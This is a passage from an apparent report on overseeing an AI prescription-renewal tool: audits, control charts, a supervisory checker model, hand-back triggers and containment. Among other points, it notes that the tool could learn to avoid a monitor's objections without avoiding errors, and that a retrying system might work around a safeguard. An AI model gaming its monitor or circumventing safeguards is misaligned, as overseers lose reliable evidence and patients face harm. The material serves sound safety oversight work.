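One remedy is to have experts judge each decision by the information available when the tool made it, regardless of the outcome. Another is to keep sending a random 5% of requests to clinicians. If hospital admissions rise both among these patients and among those whose requests go to the tool, the cause is probably something like a bad flu season. If admissions rise only in the second group, the tool is the likelier cause. This also keeps the comparison with clinicians up to date. However, severe harm from renewals is so rare that a firm answer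 could take years.

### Auditing a random sample

An audit sample is a set of cases drawn at random for expert checking after the system has acted. A 5% sample of the 2,000 daily renewals is 100 cases, which would take a physician about 3 hours and 20 minutes to check at two minutes each. A computer should draw the sample, because people tend to pick cases that look odd, and many dangerous renewals look ordinary.

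The clinics may want to audit some groups more heavily. Suppose 100 of the 2,000 patients each day have kidney disease. A plain 5% sample would include only 5 of them. The clinics could instead audit 25 patients with kidney disease and 75 others. Over 20 days, experts might find 10 serious errors among 500 patients with kidney disease (2%) and 6 among 1,500 others (0.4%). Simply adding these up gives 16 errors in 2,000 cases, or 0.8%, which is too high because the sample contains too many patients with kidney disease. Weighting each group by its share of all renewals gives the true overall rate:

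0.05 × 2% + 0.95 × 0.4% = 0.48%

The overall rate is just within the clinics' limit of 0.5%, but the rate among patients with kidney disease is four times that limit. The clinics would have good reason to remove this group from the scope statement.

Auditors can miss errors, as reviewers do during the supervised period, and they can't see what nobody recorded. Phoning a few of the sampled patients would reveal some unrecorded facts, such as a pregnancy the patient never mentioned. Auditors also need to work quickly, because reviewing June's cases at the end of July adds a month to any other delays in detecting a failure.

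### A control chart for serious errors

If the auditors check 100 cases a day and the serious error rate is 0.5%, they should find a serious error about every two days. If the rate rises to 2%, they should find about two a day. The clinics need a rule that detects this rise quickly without triggering an alarm on every bad day.

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart keeps a running score, much like Wald's sequential test. Each audited case adds or subtracts points according to how much more likely the result is at the bad rate than at the acceptable one:

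- Serious error: ln(0.02 ÷ 0.005) = +1.386
- Correct case: ln(0.98 ÷ 0.995) = −0.0152

The alarm sounds when the score reaches 5. The score can't fall below zero. Otherwise, months of good results would build up a large negative score, which a new fault would have to cancel out before it could trigger the alarm.

The table follows one invented run after the error rate has risen to 2%.

| Audited case with an error | Score just before | Score just after |
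|---|---|---|
| 45th | 0 | 1.39 |
| 90th | 0.72 | 2.10 |
| 160th | 1.06 | 2.44 |
| 190th | 2.00 | 3.39 |
| 250th | 2.49 | 3.88 |
| 290th | 3.29 | 4.67 |
| 345th | 3.85 | 5.24 (alarm) |

How long this takes on average depends on how fast the score tends to move. At a 2% error rate, it gains 0.02 × 1.386 − 0.98 × 0.0152, or about 0.0128 points per case. At 0.5%, it loses about 0.0082 points per case, apart from the floor at zero. A standard approximation then gives:

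- Cases until a true alarm: (5 − 1 + e⁻⁵) ÷ 0.0128 ≈ 310
- Cases between false alarms: (e⁵ − 5 − 1) ÷ 0.0082 ≈ 17,400

The approximation gives about three days to detect the fault and a false alarm roughly every six months. It assumes the score is exactly 5 when the alarm goes off. But the score jumps by 1.386 at each error, so three errors can never set off the alarm, and four in quick succession take the score well past 5. A calculation that follows the actual steps gives about 350 cases, or three and a half days, until a true alarm, and about 28,000 cases, or a little over nine months, between false alarms. By the time of the true alarm, the tool would have made about 140 serious errors.

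A simpler rule, raising an alarm on any day with at least three audited errors, would do worse. The clinics would detect the change in about three days, but they would get a false alarm every ten weeks.

The chart is much slower to detect smaller changes. If the true error rate rises only to 1%, the alarm takes about 1,800 audited cases on average, or 18 days. It takes just as long if the rate rises to 2% but the auditors miss half of the errors, because they then record a rate of only 1%. Detection is also slower when there are fewer cases to audit. A single clinic with 200 renewals a day and the same 5% sample would audit 10 cases a day, so it would take five weeks to detect a rise to 2%. To detect the rise sooner, the clinic could audit half of its renewals.

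### A second model as the checker

Auditors review only a small share of the AI system's actions, after they have taken effect. A second AI model could check every action beforehand. The US Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H) is funding such a checker through a heart care program called ADVOCATE.

ARPA-H's *Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)* (2026) describes two systems. A clinical agent will look after people who have heart failure or have had a heart attack, and will be able to change some prescriptions on its own. A supervisory agent will examine what the patient tells the clinical agent and what the clinical agent proposes, estimate the risk and uncertainty, and either let the action proceed or send it to a clinician. It will also be able to switch the clinical agent to a safe mode. ARPA-H says it aims to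 end the need for a clinician to approve each output.

A team at Stanford University will build the supervisory agent, according to ARPA-H. The planned checks have three stages, each using more computing power than the last: a filter for outliers, a set of rules, and an auditing agent that researches a case in depth and gives a reason for each judgment. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory will evaluate the program's results as an outside reviewer.

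ARPA-H's target is for the supervisory agent to judge the clinical agent's accuracy correctly more than 85% of the time by the end of the first development phase and more than 95% by the end of the second. The clinical agent's serious error rate should be below 5% and below 3% by the end of those phases. If 3% of outputs contained a serious error, a supervisor that approved everything would be right 97% of the time and meet the 95% target, so the evaluators should also report the share of serious errors that the supervisor catches.

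If the supervisor's sensitivity and specificity were both 95%, then in 10,000 outputs with 300 serious errors, it would stop 285 of the errors and let 15 through. It would also stop 485 sound outputs, which clinicians would have to review. This calculation assumes that the supervisor is no more likely to miss the errors that the clinical agent tends to make than other errors. If a third of the errors came from a weakness that both agents shared, the supervisor might miss all 100 of those and 10 of the other 200, letting through 110 errors instead of 15.

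The two agents are likely to share weaknesses. Both read the same medical record, so if a potassium result is missing, neither agent will have it. Language models from different companies are also trained on much of the same text, including outdated medical advice. ARPA-H requires the two agents to be developed and trained independently, partly to prevent "AI sycophancy," a model's tendency to agree too readily. But it doesn't fund new foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which companies build products, so both agents will be built on existing ones. Stanford's rule-based stage may help here, because a fixed rule such as "no renewal without a potassium result" doesn't have a language model's weaknesses.

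Using more models to check for errors helps only if the models make different mistakes. *FDA Awards Cognita Imaging $1.29M to Validate LLM-as-a-Jury Evaluation* (Pennic, 2026) describes an FDA contract to develop a "jury" of language models that evaluates AI-written radiology reports, using 1 million exams. If three models each miss 10% of errors independently, a majority vote misses 2.8%, but if all three miss the same errors, the vote still misses 10%.

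The clinics can measure the overlap by making sure the random audit includes actions that the second model approved, and by planting errors to see which ones that model misses. They should also ask the vendor whether it trains the tool on the second model's objections. If so, the tool may learn to avoid objections without learning to avoid errors, and a drop in objections would no longer be good evidence that the tool is making fewer errors.

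### What the FDA's incident database leaves out

A hospital can also look for failures that have happened elsewhere. The main US source is the FDA's Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) database. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that may involve their devices, and malfunctions likely to cause either if they happened again. Importers and facilities such as hospitals also have reporting duties.

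Babic and colleagues examined the database's records on 823 AI devices and found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Two products, a machine that identifies microbes and a home glucose monitor, account for 594 of them. They state that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the reports, but in their counts by product type, the top four account for about 82%. With either figure, the database has few or no reports on most AI devices.

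The reports also lack basic details. None of the 943 includes the location of the event, 73% don't indicate whether the reporter was a health professional, and about a third have no date. Both reports that list a death describe it as unrelated to the device. In one report of an injury, a heart scan analysis was wrongly negative, but the manufacturer traced the mistake to a human analyst.

The number of reports about a device is a poor measure of its risk. A platform for monitoring patients' heart rates had only two reports, but both described a failure to send emergency alerts. A glucose monitor had 275, many of them about user mistakes. The database doesn't record how often people use each device, so nobody can turn these counts into rates.

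Some failures can't be detected from a report about one patient. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that estimates an 80% chance of disease. If one patient turns out to be healthy, the estimate may still have been right, since one in five such patients should be healthy. But if the device gives the same estimate for 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is overestimating the risk. Drift also falls outside the reporting rules. Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers report every three months on significant changes to a device's training data and to the conditions in which hospitals use it.

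Software whose makers don't treat it as a device, such as Doctronic's renewal system, may never enter the database.

### What recalls show

In a recall, a company corrects or removes a product that has a problem. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall records. Companies had recalled 60 of the devices, some more than once. Of the 182 recalls, 109 were for diagnostic or measurement errors.

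The recalled devices were cleared through the 510(k) pathway, which doesn't require prospective tests on people. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the share for all 510(k) devices. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall (confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). These findings are a reason to audit more heavily in the first year, especially if the vendor has published no clinical study.

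In a newer analysis, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) find a weaker link between missing clinical evidence and recalls. Companies recalled 43 of the 903 devices studied, a median of 458 days after authorization. They recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. After adjusting for other characteristics, Ren and colleagues found that devices with missing information about such studies had a 39% higher risk of recall, but the plausible range ran from 16% lower to more than three times as high. The most common problems among recalled devices were with how people used them, ahead of software faults, so a hospital needs to monitor how its staff use a tool as well as the tool's output.

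A device is recalled only after someone finds a fault. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices in Lee and colleagues' study but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. These companies' devices may also have more users, who find more faults. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* reports lower rates of recalls and adverse events for AI devices than for others cleared through the 510(k) pathway. This may be because AI devices are safer, or because their failures are harder to recognize than a broken instrument.

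### Near misses and missing reports

A near miss is an error that someone catches before it causes harm, as when a pharmacist sees that a patient's new drug is dangerous with a renewed one and calls the clinic. Near misses are more common than injuries and can reveal the same faults. In August, ECRI (2026), a patient safety nonprofit, expanded its problem reporting network to cover AI errors. By November it had begun to receive reports, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026).

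A fall in near-miss reports may mean that the tool has improved or that pharmacists have become less willing to file them. The audit can help distinguish the two by showing roughly what share of errors is reported. If it implies 10 serious errors a day and staff report one a week, they are reporting about 1 error in 70. If that share stays steady, a fall in reports probably reflects fewer errors.

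The same reasoning shows why zero reported incidents is weak evidence. The rule of three assumes that someone would have found every error. When people report only some of them, the upper limit becomes:

3 ÷ (number of actions × share of errors reported)

Suppose a vendor's tool has sent 100,000 prescription renewals and nobody has reported a serious error. If every serious error were reported, the true rate would be below 3 in 100,000. If only 1 in 100 were reported, the rate could be as high as 3 in 1,000, or 300 serious errors. When nobody is required to look for errors, the share that gets reported is unknown and may be close to zero, so the lack of reports sets no useful limit on the error rate. A vendor that cites a clean record should be able to say who looked for errors and how many cases they checked.

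### Who measures performance in real use

Since September 2025, the FDA has mostly asked questions and paid others to develop methods. In a request for comment that month, it asked how organizations measure AI devices in daily use, what triggers a closer evaluation, and how they balance expert review against automated monitoring. In its August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI, the FDA raised the possibility of monitoring the underlying foundation model as well as the manufacturer's own, according to the law firm Katten (2026). That would matter to a clinic whose vendor builds on another company's model, because an update to that model could change the tool's behavior. Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the discussion paper poses 26 questions and is neither draft nor final guidance.

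A separate draft guidance from 2025 states more directly that manufacturers "should have a postmarket performance monitoring plan," according to *From Bench to Bedside*, a paper on governing health care AI.

The FDA has also contracted ECRI to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in real use. ECRI (2026) formally announced the contract on December 3. Health Data Management reported that ECRI's president, Marcus Schabacker, had told a conference in November that it was looking for hospitals to take part. He gave no timetable.

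For now, monitoring depends largely on each hospital. Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues found in *Current Use And Evaluation Of Artificial Intelligence And Predictive Models* (2025) that 61% of US hospitals using predictive models in 2023 had checked their accuracy on local data, and 44% had checked them locally for bias. Both figures would include hospitals that checked only once, before launch, so they overstate how many hospitals could detect drift.

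In 2024, 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI, according to the US health department's technology policy office (ASTP, 2025). Most of them did some evaluation or monitoring after launch, but fewer did so for most or all of their models. These surveys cover models that predict or classify, such as sepsis scores, and they predate most of the agents that now act on their own. Three quarters of hospitals also reported that several groups were accountable for evaluating their predictive AI. Such a hospital should name the person who receives the alarm when a measure crosses its control chart limit.

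## When the system must stop and hand a case to a clinician

When a patient's renewal request arrives without a recent potassium result, it needs a hand-back, in which the system stops work on the request and passes it, with the relevant information, to a clinician who can act. A control chart can't help this patient, because it can show only that the system has become less reliable, and only after days of extra errors.

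### Triggers for a single case

The clinic should write the triggers for a hand-back into the scope statement. For lisinopril renewals, they might be:

| Trigger | Example |
|---|---|
| Outside the scope | The patient asks for a higher dose |
| Missing or conflicting data | The record has no recent potassium result, or two medication lists disagree |
| Signs of an emergency | The patient mentions swollen lips, a rare reaction to lisinopril that can block the airway |
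| Low confidence | The system puts the chance that renewal is right at only 60% |
| A request for a person | The patient or a pharmacist asks to speak to someone |
| Repeated failure | The pharmacy's computer rejects the prescription three times |

A patient who asks to speak to a person shouldn't have to give a reason, because she may have noticed something that the system's questions don't cover. Limiting retries of a failed step matters because a system that keeps trying may send duplicate prescriptions or find a way around a safeguard.

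When the system hands a request to a clinician, it should also hand over any new requests from the same patient. Suppose a patient reports a pregnancy, the system stops, and an hour later she submits a new request and answers the pregnancy question differently. The system should leave both requests for the clinician.

The system can still do some of the work when it hands a case to a clinician. Liu and Liu propose withholding, downgrading or suspending an action when the conditions that support it fail. If a potassium result is merely late, for example, the system could drop to A2 for that request and prepare the prescription for a physician to sign once the result arrives.

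### Fixed rules and learned estimates

Most of these triggers can be fixed rules, such as "no renewal without a potassium result from the past 12 months." A fixed rule gives the same result for the same data, staff can test it in advance, and it works even when the model assigns high confidence to a wrong answer. But it covers only dangers that someone has anticipated. A rule that checks the answer to "Are you pregnant?" will miss a patient who answers no and adds in a comment that her period is three weeks late.

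A learned estimate of uncertainty is a number a model produces for each case, and it may respond to unusual combinations that no rule describes. The clinic has to compare many of these estimates with experts' decisions to learn whether they are meaningful, because it can't tell by inspecting a single number.

*Grading the Graders* (2026) gives a small example of a rule catching problems that a model's confidence did not reveal. In fictional cases, a language model sometimes gave a firm diagnosis without any laboratory results. A handwritten rule that checked whether the information was complete flagged all three overconfident diagnoses, including one that a human reviewer had missed, and flagged no sound ones. The researchers had adjusted the rule beforehand, and three cases are too few to show how often it would work.

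They then replaced the rule with a standard score for suspected appendicitis and calculated the range of scores that the missing results allowed. One patient could have scored anywhere from 3 to 8, so the new rule rejected a firm diagnosis. Another had no blood count but would have scored at least 7, which meant high risk, whatever the count showed, so the rule accepted the diagnosis. A clinic could similarly hand back a request with missing data only if the missing value could change the decision.

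### What hand-backs gain and what they cost

Suppose a system would decide 1,000 cases and get 20 wrong, an error rate of 2%. The clinic has it hand back the 250 cases with the highest uncertainty estimates. If those include 15 of the 20 wrong decisions, 5 remain in the other 750 cases, and the error rate there falls to 0.67%. If the uncertainty estimates are unrelated to the errors, the 250 cases will include only about 5 wrong decisions. About 15 will remain in the other 750, so the error rate there will still be about 2%.

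At four minutes each, the 250 cases handed back take a clinician 16 hours and 40 minutes in either situation. The table also shows other invented cutoffs for the informative estimate.

| Cases handed back | Wrong decisions among them | Error rate in the rest | Clinician time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 of 20 | 2% | None |
| 100 | 10 of 20 | 1.1% | 6 h 40 min |
| 250 | 15 of 20 | 0.67% | 16 h 40 min |
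| 500 | 18 of 20 | 0.4% | 33 h 20 min |

The first 100 cases handed back to clinicians take 40 minutes of their time for each wrong decision prevented. Raising the number of cases from 250 to 500 takes more than five and a half hours for each additional wrong decision prevented.

If all 20 wrong decisions were serious errors, none of these cutoffs would meet both of the clinic's earlier limits, which were 0.5% of all requests for serious errors and 10% for needless referrals. With 250 hand-backs, the 5 remaining errors are exactly 0.5% of requests, but 235 of the hand-backs are needless, or 23.5% of requests. With 100 hand-backs, the needless ones fall to 9%, but 10 serious errors, or 1%, get through. To meet both limits, the clinic would need a better system, a more informative estimate or a narrower scope.

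The calculation also assumes that clinicians decide the returned cases correctly. These are often the hardest cases, so the clinic should audit them too.

### Confidence thresholds

The simplest way to use an uncertainty estimate is to set a threshold. For example, the system might act when its confidence is at least 90% and otherwise hand the case to a clinician. The threshold guarantees a maximum error rate only if the confidence is calibrated, meaning that decisions with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. On average, no more than 10% of the decisions above the threshold should then be wrong. A model that is calibrated on exam questions may not be calibrated on a clinic's patients.

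Even on the same questions, models can have different error rates at the same probability threshold. In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026) tested 13 "decision models," which choose among set options and give each one a probability. JEV was wrong on 1.7% of the answers to which it gave a probability of at least 0.90, and Solar Decide Flash was wrong on 12.8%.

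JEV's probabilities were a very good guide to which of its answers were wrong. It answered 149 of the 1,273 questions incorrectly. If it had handed back every question on which its probability was below 0.90, it would have handed back 396 questions (31%), including 134 of those it got wrong. Its error rate would have fallen from 11.7% on all the questions to 1.7% on those it kept, which is still too high for sending prescriptions unsupervised.

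The probabilities can also change when the same question is asked again. JEV gave its answer exactly the same probability in all three runs on only 45% of questions. The changes were small on average, but Freyer and colleagues point out that an answer could score 0.89 in one run and 0.91 in the next, so chance could decide whether anyone reviews it. A clinic should keep the first score for each request, or patients who resubmit will get extra chances to avoid review.

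When a model is very accurate, most of the cases it hands to a clinician are ones it got right. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Luna made only four errors in each language on a set of specialty exam questions in Spanish and English. If every answer to which the model gave a probability below 0.90 had been handed back, clinicians would have reviewed 37 Spanish answers to catch three errors and 45 English answers to catch four. The model's probabilities were lower than its accuracy justified, so a lower threshold might have reduced the number of reviews, but four errors in each language are too few to determine what that threshold should be.

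### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets the threshold from a sample of cases with known answers, and its guarantee doesn't require the model's confidence to be calibrated. For renewals, a simple version would work like this:

1. Experts decide 1,000 past requests, the calibration set. The system gives a probability to "renew" and to "refuse" for each one.
2. Each request gets a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the system gave to the experts' decision. A high score means that the system considered the right decision unlikely.
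3. The clinic finds the value that 95% of the scores don't exceed. Suppose it is 0.7.
4. For a new request, the system keeps every decision with a score of 0.7 or less, which means a probability of at least 30%. If it gives "renew" 90% and "refuse" 10%, only "renew" remains and the system acts. If it gives them 60% and 40%, both remain and the case goes to a clinician.

The method guarantees that the decisions it keeps will include the right one at least 95% of the time. *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) used this method with a 90% target on medical exam questions and found that the number of options kept was a useful sign of when a model should decline to answer.

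The guarantee covers all requests together, including those the system hands back to a clinician. When both decisions remain, one of them must be right, so all the errors are among the requests with only one decision left. With a 95% target, if the system acts on 750 of 1,000 requests, as many as 50 of those actions could be wrong, or 6.7%. To keep the error rate among its actions below 0.5%, the clinic would need a target of about 99.6%.

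The guarantee is also an average over patients. Suppose 5% of patients have kidney disease. If the right decision is kept for only 60% of them but for 97% of the rest, the overall figure is still just above 95%. The clinic can address this by using a separate calibration set for each important group.

The 95% guarantee assumes that new requests resemble those in the calibration set, so it may no longer hold if drift changes the patients or their data. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026), a paper on confidence in medical image models, cites research showing that, after such shifts, conformal guarantees were weaker than they appeared. It also cites evidence that declining to answer can harm patients with rarer conditions even when a model's average calibration looks good.

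### Learning to defer

A threshold is based only on how likely the system is to be wrong, but the clinician may be no more likely to get the case right. In learning to defer, a second model, the rejector, learns which cases to hand to the clinician. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (2026) describes the method's goal as the lowest overall expected cost, counting both errors and the cost of asking an expert.

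Suppose the clinic treats a wrong renewal as equivalent to losing 1,000 minutes of a clinician's time. For one request, the system has a 2% chance of being wrong, so its expected loss is 20 minutes. A clinician has a 1% chance of being wrong, an expected loss of 10 minutes, and needs four minutes to handle the request, for a total of 14. The rejector therefore hands the case back to the clinician. If the system's chance of error were 1.2%, its expected loss would be 12 minutes and it would act.

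In theory, with enough training data, a rejector (a model trained to decide which cases to hand to a clinician) approaches the lowest average loss that the system and clinicians can achieve together, provided that future patients and clinicians resemble those in the training data. In *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, Wundram and Baumgartner (2025) compared rejectors with ordinary uncertainty estimates on eye data, including data unlike what the models were trained on, and concluded that uncertainty estimates may be a promising way to decide when to defer.

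The hand-back itself may also change how clinicians behave. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians to treat patients with acute respiratory failure in written cases based on real records. An AI model estimated the chance of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. For some clinicians, the researchers replaced the model's wrong estimates, and a few correct ones, with the message "the model defers to you."

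| Decisions where the model was wrong or deferred | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician without AI | 62% | 31% |
| Clinician sees the wrong estimate | 50% | 41% |
| Clinician sees that the model defers | 55% | 42% |

Compared with clinicians working without AI, those who saw that the model had deferred were more likely to miss needed treatments. They may have taken the missing pneumonia estimate as a sign that the patient didn't have pneumonia, although they had confirmed beforehand that a deferral didn't mean that. The model still gave estimates for other possible conditions, which may have drawn attention away from pneumonia, so handing the whole case to the clinician might do less harm. The increase in missed treatments was 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and 2 points among those who had, but the study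 was too small to test that difference.

### How well confidence predicts errors

A language model's confidence can be measured by prompting it for a number or by using the probability it assigns to each word. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* found that the word probabilities of several older models were better calibrated than their stated confidence. Companies don't always give customers access to these probabilities, so a clinic may have to rely on the stated number.

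Some models' stated confidence is fairly close to their accuracy on ordinary questions. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) gave five models 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. GPT-5, released in 2025, was right 83% of the time with an average confidence of 81%, while GPT-4o was right 78% of the time with an average confidence of 91%.

The researchers then replaced the right answer to each question with the option "insufficient information." GPT-5 chose this option only 19% of the time and GPT-4o 38%. Tahermazandarani and colleagues conclude that the models' confidence doesn't reflect missing information, but their figures are more encouraging for GPT-5. Its average confidence fell to 69%, and its confidence was 80% or more in only about a quarter of its wrong answers, compared with about two thirds for GPT-4o. A threshold of 80% would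 therefore have caught most of GPT-5's wrong answers. The test was also slightly unfair, because the questions still contained all the facts and lacked only the right answer.

Conflicting evidence may cause more trouble than missing evidence. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, Nazzal (2026) asked GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, to distinguish Alzheimer-type decline from memory problems caused by depression in invented cases. The model's confidence fell when information was missing. But when moderate evidence for Alzheimer's conflicted with signs of depression, it was right in only 4 of 9 trials, with an average confidence of 73%. A fixed rule that sends cases with conflicting evidence to a clinician would help.

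Machcha and colleagues found that giving models an explicit option to decline made them decline more safely, while larger models and more elaborate instructions helped little. A renewal system should therefore include "pass to a clinician" as an explicit option from the start. All of these tests used exam questions or invented cases, and several used models that companies have since replaced, so the clinic still needs to compare the system's confidence with its errors in the clinic's own silent trial.

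### Emergencies

Several teams tested in 2026 whether consumer chatbots recognize emergencies. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues wrote 60 case descriptions and varied details such as the patient's race and whether relatives played down the symptoms (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues used 112 psychiatric cases (*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, 2026). In July, Xiao, Liao and colleagues asked three chatbots 150 questions about breathing problems (*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, 2026).

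| Test | Emergencies rated too low | Cases rated too urgent |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Health (Ramaswamy and colleagues) | 52% | 65% of cases suitable for home care |
| 15 chatbots, psychiatry (Weilnhammer and colleagues) | 5.5% | 61% of non-emergencies |
| ChatGPT-5.5 (Xiao and colleagues) | 8% | 5–7% of answers across the three chatbots |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (Xiao and colleagues) | 16% | As above |
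| Grok 4.1 (Xiao and colleagues) | 22% | As above |

ChatGPT Health's 52% miss rate comes from 64 responses about two conditions, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. In a separate set of 128 responses about strokes, severe allergic reactions and other textbook emergencies, ChatGPT Health missed none. OpenAI told Pulse Today, a British publication for health professionals, that the study didn't reflect typical use of the product.

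The form of the answer also affects the result. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave six other models the basic versions of the same emergencies. The models underestimated the urgency of 17% of them when they had to follow the original exam-style instructions and 50% when they replied freely to a message written like a patient's. In every free reply that missed, the model advised same-day care, which the scorers counted as less urgent than going to an emergency department now. That is a much smaller mistake than telling someone to wait two days, but it could still be dangerous for a person whose inhaler has stopped working.

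A confidence threshold would not have caught the psychiatric misses. The chatbots rated their confidence as high in all 23 misses and in 96% of their answers overall. They often detected that the patient was getting much worse but recommended care within 24 to 48 hours because the patient had no active suicidal intent or other standard sign of an emergency.

Safeguards built for emergencies can also fail. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health with the case of a man who had thought about taking a lot of pills. It displayed its crisis banner in all 16 versions that gave only his symptoms and in none of the 16 that added normal laboratory results. *Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot* reports that a public chatbot about Parkinson's disease did not start its emergency protocol during an explicitly suicidal conversation. The chatbot's operators reviewed conversations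 only afterwards.

A renewal clinic should therefore have an emergency check that is separate from the main model and errs toward false alarms. Suppose 1 request in 1,000 mentions an emergency and the check also stops 2% of the others. With 200 requests a day, a clinician would review about four false alarms a day, which would take about 16 minutes, and one real emergency every five days. A consumer chatbot's check can't err as far toward false alarms, because they send people to crowded emergency departments. The clinic should test its check with planted messages that include irrelevant details, such as normal blood results.

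Advice to seek emergency care doesn't ensure that the patient receives it. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, describes one study in which 53% of patients whom the software rated as emergencies did not go to an emergency department within 48 hours. Some may not have needed to go, but somebody should have called to find out.

### The handover

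A hand-back is complete when a named clinician has accepted the case. Until then the system should keep track of it, and if nobody accepts it within the time limit, alert a second person. The recipient and the limit depend on the reason:

| Reason | Who receives the case | Time limit | What protects the patient meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swollen lips | Clinician on duty, by phone | 5 minutes | An immediate message to call emergency services |
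| Possible pregnancy | Clinician on duty | 2 hours | No renewal, and a message to speak to the clinic before the next dose |
| No potassium result | Nurse who can arrange a blood test | 1 working day | A short supply, if a physician has approved this in advance |
| Pharmacy rejects the prescription | Clinic staff | 1 working day | A call to the pharmacy before the tablets run out |

Clinicians should write the messages to patients in advance. The time limits should be shorter for a patient who is about to run out of tablets, because doing nothing also carries a risk.

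The clinician needs a one-screen summary. It should start with the reason for the hand-back and the open question, then give the relevant facts with their dates and sources. It should also state what the system has already done and told the patient, so that the clinician doesn't send a second prescription or contradict the first message. Given what Jabbour and colleagues found, "pregnancy not ruled out" is probably safer than "the system defers to you," although they didn't test the alternative wording. The system's recommendation can stay hidden until the clinician has decided.

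Clinicians also need enough time for the cases the system hands back. If it returns 50 of 200 daily requests and each takes four minutes, clinicians need 3 hours and 20 minutes a day. A clinic that sets aside only 3 hours will handle 45 of the 50, and after 20 working days 100 patients will be waiting. The clinic should send fewer requests through the system rather than lower the confidence threshold, which would clear the queue by letting the system decide the most doubtful cases.

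When no clinician is free, the system should stop accepting requests that it might have to hand over, tell patients how long they will wait, and direct urgent cases to a service that is open. If handovers rise sharply across many patients, the clinic may have to switch off the whole system.

### Leaving automatic mode: insulin pumps

Automated insulin delivery systems have to deal with this problem many times a day. When the glucose sensor under the skin fails, the pump's software has no current readings to base the dose on, but stopping the insulin could make the patient dangerously ill within hours.

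The international standard IEC 60601-1-10 covers medical devices that measure something in the body and adjust treatment in response. It addresses how a device should leave automatic control and enter a "fallback mode." Medtronic's MiniMed 670G insulin pump, which the FDA approved in 2016, did this in two steps, so the patient kept receiving insulin even while asleep. It first delivered a cautious fixed rate for up to 90 minutes. If the problem continued, the pump returned to the patient's preset program, and the patient took over the adjustments.

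The 670G also showed how tiring frequent exits can be. It could leave automatic mode when it lost the sensor signal, when glucose stayed high, or when it spent too long at its maximum or minimum insulin rate, and it often required a finger-prick test before resuming. Each exit had a sensible reason, but together they caused alarms, interrupted sleep and extra work. At some US clinics, about a third of users gave up automatic mode within a year and lost its benefits. Later models relaxed some of the exit rules.

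Clinicians who receive too many needless hand-backs may stop reading them carefully. The clinic should record how often each trigger leads a clinician to change the decision. If missing potassium results cause 100 hand-backs a month and almost none change the outcome, the clinic could order the blood test a month before each renewal is due. It should keep a trigger for swollen lips even if that trigger is nearly always a false alarm.

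## Limiting the harm of a failure

Handing a case back to a person protects the patient only if the system detects that something is wrong. If it doesn't, it keeps making errors until someone notices and switches it off. Containment means setting limits that keep such a failure small, reversible and traceable, even if no one has noticed it.

### How many errors get out

The number to keep down is:

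extra errors = actions per day × days until shutdown × added error rate

If the serious error rate jumps from 0.5% to 2% at the group of clinics whose tool sends 2,000 renewals a day, the control chart raises the alarm after about three and a half days. By then the tool has sent 7,000 renewals, and the increase has caused 105 serious errors on top of the 35 that would have happened anyway. Each further day before shutdown adds 30 more, so if the alarm sounds on Friday evening and nobody acts until Monday morning, the delay adds 75.

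Giving the tool less work doesn't reduce the number of renewals it issues before the alarm if the audit rate stays fixed at 5%. The chart needs about 350 audited cases to raise an alarm, and 350 is 5% of 7,000. At 500 renewals a day, the auditors check only 25 a day, so the alarm comes after two weeks instead of three and a half days, and the same 7,000 renewals have gone out.

| Renewals a day | Audits a day | Days until the alarm | Renewals sent by then | Extra serious errors |
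|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 100 | 3.5 | 7,000 | 105 |
| 500 | 25 | 14 | 7,000 | 105 |
| 500 | 100 | 3.5 | 1,750 | 26 |
| 2,000 | 400 | 0.9 | 1,750 | 26 |

Protection depends on the share of renewals audited, so clinics that start a tool at low volume should not reduce the number of audits. Auditing 400 renewals a day would give the same protection at full volume, but it would take 13 hours and 20 minutes of physicians' time each day, and the chart would give a false alarm about every ten weeks. Lower volume by itself does help with faults that are found on a fixed schedule, such as in a monthly report.

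### Limits on each action

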